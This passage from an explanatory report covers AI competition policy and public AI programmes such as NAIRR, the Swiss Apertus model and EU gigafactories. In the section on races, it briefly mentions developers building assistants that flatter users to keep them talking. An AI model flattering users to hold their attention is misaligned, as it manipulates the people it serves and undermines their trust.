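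Non-discrimination rules require a supplier to offer rivals the same terms it gives its own products. Railways and telephone companies have long faced such rules. The rules might forbid an AI developer from suddenly cutting off access, as happened to Windsurf, or require it to release a new model to outside builders on the same day its own products get it. They would need a security exception, because a model like Claude Mythos Preview shouldn't go to everyone at once. Someone other than the developer would have to check that the developer's security reasons were genuine.

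A developer that charges competitors the same price for its model as it charges itself can still drive them out of business. For example, a developer might sell a coding agent for $20 a month and charge every coding company, including its own coding division, $18 for the model use that each subscriber needs. If other costs are $5, an independent company would pay $23 to earn $20, and would soon close. The developer's own division makes the same loss on paper, but serving the model costs the parent company only $6, so it earns $9 per subscriber. A regulator could compare the subscription price with the charge for model use and forbid this practice, as telecoms regulators sometimes do, but it would need to know the true cost of running a model that changes every few months.

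Separating a company's AI business from the businesses it supplies removes its motive to favor its own products over its customers'. A model company that sold no coding agent would want as many coding companies as possible to buy from it, and a cloud company that had no model would have no reason to hold scarce chips back from model developers. Congress imposed this kind of separation on American railways in 1906, when it stopped them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Courts are more cautious about ordering companies to split up. In 2024 a US judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but a year later the judge declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI had brought new competition.

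Separating cloud businesses from model developers would help builders who depend on both, and probably independent developers who need to rent chips. But it could hurt long-term research. Google paid for AlphaFold and its hurricane model with profits from other businesses, and a separate Google DeepMind might have to spend its money on a better coding agent instead. OpenAI and Anthropic also reached the frontier with cloud companies' money. A milder rule could let cloud companies keep their investments but ban exclusive contracts and stop them from seeing their partners' sales figures. This would address the problems the FTC staff found without making AI research depend on its own income.

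### If the boom ends

All of this assumes that start-ups can stay in business if nobody shuts them out. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, has argued that an AI bust could let large firms absorb small ones. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have profits from other businesses, while a developer that relies on new investment every year could run out of money within months.

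A bust would also make merger review harder. US authorities can allow an otherwise illegal purchase if the target is about to fail and no other available buyer would harm competition less, and in a crash many companies could make that argument at once. Market concentration would depend heavily on who took over the failed companies' business. If five developers with 20% of the market each became three because one of them bought two others, the HHI would rise from 2,000 to 4,400. If the customers of the two failed companies spread evenly over the three survivors, it would rise to about 3,330. Authorities could prepare by requiring failing developers to look for several buyers and to sell their chips separately from their models.

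Some alternatives might do better after a bust. Chips and engineers would become cheaper, and researchers with an unfashionable method could afford more of both. But they would still need funding at a time when investors had just lost a lot of money on AI.

### Bottlenecks and races

Some of the tightest bottlenecks are beyond the reach of any single authority. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some advanced chips. An American court could fine a foreign company for breaking US law, but it couldn't create a second supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. Governments can also have conflicting aims. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers, and the United States later restricted the chips Nvidia could sell there. In 2025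 China's regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken its antimonopoly law in connection with that deal.

Even successful enforcement may not widen the range of AI that companies develop. If a competition case let a sixth company train a frontier chatbot, prices might fall, but the company would probably start with coding, like the first five. Rivals can also compete in harmful ways, such as cutting safety tests to launch sooner or building assistants that flatter users to keep them talking. Europe's competition chief is more hopeful, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition probably reduces some risks, such as everyone depending on one company's flawed model. It does little about the dangers each developer creates for the public, since customers who want a better coding agent won't necessarily pay for safeguards that protect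 other people. Those dangers need safety rules, and a narrow exemption from competition law that lets developers discuss safety may help.

ICLE sees intense rivalry among AI assistants and argues for restraint, because it doubts that authorities can improve on that rivalry by guessing where the market will go. Joint ownership can also lower prices, because a combined company doesn't have to add one profit margin on top of another. These are good reasons to be wary of permanent rules on market structure, and falling model prices support them. They are weaker for chips, where Nvidia's lead has lasted through several generations of models.

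The OECD warns that acting too early can discourage investment or lock in the market's current structure, while acting too late can leave a dominant company that nobody can challenge. Delay does more harm with some tools than with others. A government can write a rule on cloud switching almost as well in 2028 as in 2026, but Hugging Face will be much harder to separate from Nvidia once the two have shared staff, software and customers for a few years. The authorities therefore need to settle the conditions before the deal closes. If they approve it relying only on Nvidia's assurances and the platform becomes less neutral, their main remedy will be the kind of case that kept Intel in court for 16 years.

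## Can public funding and public choice open other paths?

Competition law can't make a company try an idea that would lose money. Governments can support such ideas by creating or funding developers that don't need to make a profit. This is one purpose of public AI, meaning models or compute that public bodies fund, own or govern for public purposes. Governments can also use taxes, subsidies, prizes and purchases to change which work is profitable for existing developers. Both approaches require someone to decide which kinds of AI deserve support.

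### Three public projects

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers compute, data and models that their universities can't afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF describes its purpose as supporting risky research long before anyone can sell the results, which markets tend to neglect in Acemoglu's model. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes one in which doctoral students in Utah tested whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a supercomputer in Texas.

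NAIRR is becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, which will run a national portal and train users. Federal, academic and private providers supply the compute. NSF has also announced a $100 million program for state and regional computing hubs.

Switzerland has trained its own language model, Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the project began because Switzerland had just opened a public supercomputer, Alps, with 11,000 Nvidia chips, and researchers wanted to know whether it could handle frontier-scale work. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which also understands images and sound. It comes in two sizes,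 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the whole project had 9 million chip-hours. The team shared Alps with other scientists, and for about two weeks Apertus could train only at night and at weekends because another project needed the entire machine.

The European Union is planning on a much larger scale. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000. A site with 100,000 chips would be roughly four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026).

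Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) divides the €30 billion advertised for the gigafactories into up to €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors. But the EU has committed only about €1 billion, which it expects member states to match, and anything more depends on its next long-term budget. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that decisions on the winners are expected by early 2027. The sites should be running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), so they have no results to judge yet.

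### How small is public AI?

| | Money | Compute | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million for an operations center, $100 million for related hubs | time on partners' machines | more than 800 projects |
| Apertus 1.5 | a public grant of compute | 9 million chip-hours | two open models |
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion planned, about €1 billion firm from the EU | at least 600,000 chips if all seven open | none yet |
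| OpenAI, for comparison | $50 billion for compute in 2026 | 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | ChatGPT and Codex |

OpenAI's planned spending comes to about $137 million a day, roughly what the NAIRR operations center and the regional hubs cost together. This comparison understates NAIRR because it leaves out the machines that partners contribute. The chips in Alps have about the same rated power as an H100, so OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied all of Apertus 1.5's chip-hours in a little over five hours.

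The planned gigafactories would come closer to OpenAI's scale. If each of their 600,000 chips is worth four H100s, together they would have 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI will have almost 10 million by mid-2028 even if its compute only doubles every year, which is slower than it grew in 2025. The gigafactories would also divide their capacity among seven sites and many users. The full €30 billion, or $34 billion at the rate DW (2026) uses, is less than OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 alone.

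Governments would need far more money than this to outperform OpenAI at frontier AI development, but much less to try methods and uses that OpenAI does not pursue.

### Does a public model do anything different?

One objection to public AI is that it copies the leading developers a year or two late. Apertus mostly does copy their methods. It is trained to predict text, then goes through the usual further training on example answers, reinforcement learning and preference training. It sometimes even identifies itself as another provider's model, especially in less widely spoken languages. Xu and colleagues found nothing in their later training data that would explain this, and they suspect the cause is AI-written web pages or reasoning text produced by other developers' models.

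Apertus differs more in whom it serves. The table compares translations by the smaller Apertus 1.5 model with those by EuroLLM, another publicly funded European model, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral. Bilingual raters scored the translations from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had written them.

| Translation | Apertus 1.5 | EuroLLM | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh | 77.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
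| English to Bernese German | 34.2 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| English to Dutch | 73.8 | 85.0 | 71.3 |
| English to Hindi | 69.5 | 75.9 | 67.3 |

Romansh is a national language of Switzerland, but only tens of thousands of people speak it. The previous Apertus scored 51.8 on the same task, and Xu and colleagues attribute the large lead to training aimed specifically at Romansh. Some of the authors and their professional contacts did the rating, and the comparison leaves out the best closed models, which might also do well. Even so, the project put effort into a language that no company would choose for its sales potential.

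Apertus is also unusually open. Most notable models of 2025 came without their training code, while the Apertus team published its data, code and intermediate versions. Researchers have used these to study the model's internal workings. When they suppressed its handling of a widely spoken language, translation into related smaller ones such as Galician and Afrikaans got worse, but suppressing its handling of the smaller languages had almost no effect on the larger one. Adding more text in a small language may therefore not be enough to improve how the model handles it. The team also published the charter of principles it used in training, so an organisation that disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model.

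Apertus has serious weaknesses. On a test of short factual questions, the larger model answered 23% correctly and 60% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Its training wasn't designed for agents, which now earn the leading developers much of their money. On simple uses of software tools, it scored 1.5 points below Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. A coding company wouldn't replace Claude with Apertus, but a Swiss canton that wants to translate letters into Romansh on its own computers might well choose it. A compressed version of the larger model fits on a single chip with 96 gigabytes of memory.

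### A shared research commons

Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks, proposes a research commons that would be more ambitious than NAIRR. It would bring together people from many institutions and give them frontier-scale compute, the best available models and engineering support, with contributions from governments, philanthropists and companies. He cites the internet as a precedent. Telecom and computing companies had good reason to build closed networks, but Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it without permission.

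The comparison is limited because researchers can't all use the same chip at once, as they can a protocol. A commons would therefore need somebody to ration its compute, and that person could become a gatekeeper too.

Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. A commons with $2 billion could train one model much like those already on sale. Or it could spend $1 billion testing 200 unusual methods at $5 million each, then divide the rest among the five that did best. If each method independently has a 1% chance of being a real advance, there is an 87% chance that the 200 include at least one.

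The cheap tests would miss any method that works only at very large scale. Running 200 of them fits Konwinski's aim of not recreating the frontier laboratories in his commons, but he also wants researchers to be able to work at the frontier, which takes at least some very large training runs. A commons could lower the cost of that work by starting from open-weight models, but its researchers would then inherit the methods they hoped to get away from.

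### Does the money go back to the same companies?

Common Wealth, a British think tank, warned in *Take Back the Future* (2024) that AI industrial policies often risk sending public money to big technology companies without changing how the industry works. The three public projects support this warning. Alps runs on Nvidia chips, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls help from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE instrumental. NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the gigafactories can get chips. The Apertus models reach their users through Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy.

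The objection is largely right about where the money goes, at least for chips, but it is weaker on who makes the decisions. Nvidia sold the chips in Alps, but Swiss universities decided what to train on them. A public body has more independence when it buys or owns machines than when it accepts gifts. NAIRR looks more exposed to company influence, because a company that contributes compute can usually stop, and researchers may hesitate to propose work that would annoy it.

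Public buyers can also attach conditions. The gigafactories may reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups, which could give a new chip design its first large customer. A government could require publicly funded software to run on at least two makers' chips, which would weaken Hooker's hardware lottery a little. Common Wealth suggests giving cooperatives and other democratically owned organisations preferential access to public compute, but it is more wary of state ownership because governments might use AI for surveillance and war.

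### Steering companies toward other products

When companies already know how to build a product but can't sell it at a profit, a government that wants it built has to change the rewards for building it. New public laboratories do little to help in such cases.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when it is worth steering innovation for the sake of workers. In their framework, this depends partly on whether an innovation makes labour more useful or replaces it, how much labour goes into the goods affected, and how well paid the affected workers are. An innovation that raises demand for low-paid workers counts for more than one that raises demand for lawyers. In a 2021 version, Korinek and Stiglitz gave intelligent assistants that make people more productive as an example of a labour-friendly innovation.

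They find that steering is more valuable when the social safety net works badly. Suppose one technology would bring owners $160 and cost workers $60, a total gain of $100. Another would bring workers $80 and owners nothing. If the government could move money without waste, it should allow the first technology, tax owners $140 and give it to workers. Workers would then be $80 better off and owners $20. But if a quarter of the tax money disappeared in administration and avoidance, the government would have to tax owners $187 to leave workers equally well off, which is more than the owners gained. In this example, the worker-friendly technology becomes the better choice once more than an eighth of the money is lost.

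As AI improves and devalues labour, though, the benefits of steering rise at first and then fall. If a day's work is worth only $20, a tool that makes the worker 50% more productive adds $10 a day. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that past some point governments should rely more on redistribution, and steer technology towards people's well-being instead of their productivity.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) turn the idea into policy. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by letting people do more. Two of their three imaginary tools for maintaining aircraft show the difference. One directs an untrained person through every step, so airlines no longer need skilled mechanics. The other suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, handles the paperwork and generates practice cases. Both could run on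 the same language model, so a tax office would have trouble telling them apart.

Any special tax on automation has this problem. Acemoglu and colleagues instead propose equal tax rates on hiring and training people and on buying equipment or software, so nobody would have to decide which software counts as a robot. In the earlier example of a $100 worker and a $110 machine, the worker would still be cheaper after tax. But equal rates only remove the tax incentive to automate. They don't add any reward for the benefits that the mechanic's assistant brings to people outside the airline.

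Public purchasing gives governments more control. In 2023 government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care, and 92% of US school spending was public. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that governments set goals for AI that helps nurses and teachers, buy tools that meet those goals, and pay for care that nurse practitioners give with AI's help. Officials would need to know enough about AI to judge what they were buying, so the proposal includes a federal team of experts to advise agencies. They also suggest giving workers a say over AI, protecting workers against companies copying their expertise, and loosening licensing rules so that people with better tools can do more kinds of work.

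The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. That would pay for about three weeks of OpenAI's compute in 2026, but it is a lot of money for a neglected question such as how to design AI that improves a person's judgement. This question matters because some combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone.

The whole programme assumes that experts will remain useful partners to AI for a long time. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI that outperforms people at everything is a long way off, and they expect AI to work better alongside most experts than in place of them. That assumption already looks less safe for programmers, because AI agents can finish long coding tasks from a single instruction. If it fails more widely, the time when Korinek and Stiglitz would switch to redistribution will come sooner.

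### How a guaranteed purchase works

A government can also create demand for a product that does not exist yet. In an advance purchase commitment, it promises to buy the product at a set price if somebody makes one that is good enough.

Suppose a company is considering building a reading tutor in Yoruba. It would spend $12 million recording children's speech and writing and testing lessons, and would have a 75% chance of producing a tutor that works. Running the tutor would cost $8 per pupil a year, and families could pay $10. If a million pupils used it for three years, the company would earn $2 per pupil each year, or $6 million in total, towards its development costs. Its expected result is a loss of $7.5 million (0.75 × 6 − 12), so it doesn't start the project.

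Now the government promises to buy a million places a year for three years at $14 each if the tutor passes an independent test. A working tutor would earn the company 3 million × $6, or $18 million, and the expected result becomes a profit of $1.5 million (0.75 × 18 − 12). The government charges families $10 a place and pays the other $4 itself, a total of $12 million if the tutor passes and nothing if it fails.

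A grant of $9 million would give the company the same expected profit and cost the government the same on average, since the promise costs $12 million three times out of four. But the government would lose the grant if the tutor failed. Under the promise, though, the company has to find $12 million before it receives anything. Google could do that easily, while a small team in Lagos would need a lender who trusted the government to pay. Purchase commitments may therefore favour large companies unless small grants cover the early work.

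Falling AI prices create another difficulty. If the running cost dropped from $8 to $2 in the first month, the company would earn $36 million instead of $18 million, and taxpayers would pay far too much. A contract could avoid this by lowering the guaranteed price as costs fall.

In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation did something similar when they committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies had already done much of the development work, so the scheme is better evidence that a guarantee can increase supply than that it can start research. The gigafactories rely on a related arrangement, in which EuroHPC JU, an EU body, and several countries will buy compute time from the winning sites (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). This gives private investors a customer they can count on.

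### Do governments pick badly?

A failing public project may survive because closing it would embarrass somebody. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that public funding can interfere with the competition that separates good ideas from bad ones. They suggest prizes like those of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which specify the result and leave the method open. They also point to China, which funds many rival companies in an industry and lets most of them fail, though they aren't sure that so many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States.

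If a prize meant to encourage varied approaches goes entirely to one winner, rivals may all choose similar methods, as in Dasgupta and Maskin's model. Several smaller prizes, or an extra prize for a method that nobody else tried, would give rivals more reason to differ.

The harm from bad choices depends on how a programme is designed. NAIRR has more than 800 projects, so it can survive hundreds of mistakes. The gigafactories are a much bigger bet on one idea, that Europe's problem is a shortage of very large data centres. Governments will choose the sites in 2027 based on what AI seems to need then. If the best methods of 2030 need different chips, the public will have paid for time on the wrong machines. Shorter contracts would reduce that risk but make it harder to attract the €20 billion from investors.

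Getting people to use a technology is also easier than choosing a good one. After a 2009 law offered US hospitals money to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that refused, adoption rose from about 10% to nearly all hospitals in less than a decade. Many doctors still complain that the systems give them more paperwork. A programme for AI in schools should therefore pay for what pupils learn rather than for the number of classrooms using AI, which is a poor measure of whether it helps.

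### Asking the public

Common Wealth argues that AI policy has no target comparable to climate policy's tonnes of carbon emitted, because people want different things from AI and some of those things conflict. In an example it borrows from Nik Marda of the non-profit Mozilla, the market is more likely to produce AI that helps landlords screen tenants than AI that helps tenants screen landlords. An official could reasonably fund either, but tenants may disagree with the official's choice.

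A citizens' assembly is one way to find out which AI futures the public wants. Organisers choose people by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members hear from experts with opposing views, discuss the question over several days and agree on recommendations. Unlike a poll, this gives them time to learn about each option's drawbacks. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the EU presidency, brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI. No government had to act on their conclusions.

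Anthropic ran a less demanding exercise in 2023, when it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It trained an experimental model on the results and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for Claude 3. Public input changed a real decision, though a small one. Participants were choosing how a chatbot should behave after Anthropic had already decided to build it.

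### Working backwards from a good future

Backcasting means starting with a future that people want and working backward to find how society could get there. In a made-up example, the goal is that by 2036 every child can learn to read with an AI tutor in their own language. Schools would need time to try the tutors, so working versions would have to exist by 2033. By 2030, developers would need recordings of children speaking each language, so someone would have to start collecting them soon. A forecast that extended current trends might leave out those recordings, since nobody makes money from them.

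*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day trial of the method. RAND, a US research organisation, held it in Washington in June 2024 with the Long Run Institute, which applies history to current decisions. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, and most already had ties to one of the organisers. They worked in two groups, each with a different picture of 2045. In one, billions of people vote on local and global questions through an open-source AI system, and robots do most daily tasks. In the other, AI-enhanced and ordinary people live together peacefully and work ten hours a week.

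Each group imagined that it had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how the world got there, and a journalist interviewed its spokesperson about the book. The organisers then presented historical cases of job losses, investment bubbles and monopolies, after which the groups revised their stories.

In the morning, participants mostly objected to the futures they had been given. One group doubted that a decentralised voting system would make good use of expert knowledge, and the other pointed out that some people like their work. After the history lessons, they talked more broadly about how institutions might change. Lempert and colleagues think the history lessons helped, but the study had no comparison group, and participants may just have been more comfortable with the task by the afternoon.

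By the end, participants wanted more flexible regulation, more AI expertise in government, new approaches to monopoly and more cooperation between countries. They worried that universities could no longer reproduce the work of commercial laboratories, and that large companies' proposals for licences might be an attempt to capture the regulators. Their requests were mostly about how to govern AI rather than which AI to build. Lempert and colleagues report no decision that changed as a result, which isn't surprising for a trial run with no formal link to any decision-maker.

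The choice of futures also limits what participants can find by backcasting. RAND's staff and an outside group had written both scenarios, and each assumed that AI would transform almost everything by 2045. Nobody worked back from a future with modest, cheap AI and well-staffed schools. Lempert and colleagues recommend that participants write their own scenarios next time, and that organisers invite ordinary citizens and perhaps add a citizens' assembly.

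### Giving participation some force

Common Wealth argues that public input without power amounts to little more than a survey. Its example is the oversight board that Meta set up to review content decisions. Meta didn't act on more than 40% of the board's recommendations. It presumably followed many of the others, so the board had some influence, but Meta decided which recommendations to adopt.

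Assemblies can matter more when a binding decision follows. In 2017 an Irish citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters did so in a referendum the next year. A referendum suits a yes-or-no question much better than a choice between hundreds of research projects.

For AI, it may be more practical to give an assembly control of only part of a budget. The assembly could choose broad goals, such as tools for tenants or models for small languages, and scientists could then pick the projects most likely to achieve them. If an assembly directed 5% of the €1 billion the EU has committed, it would have €50 million, enough for ten of the $5 million tests in the earlier example with some left over. If governments supplied the full €10 billion, the same share would be €500 million. The assembly could still choose badly, but others would set the priorities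 for the remaining 95%.
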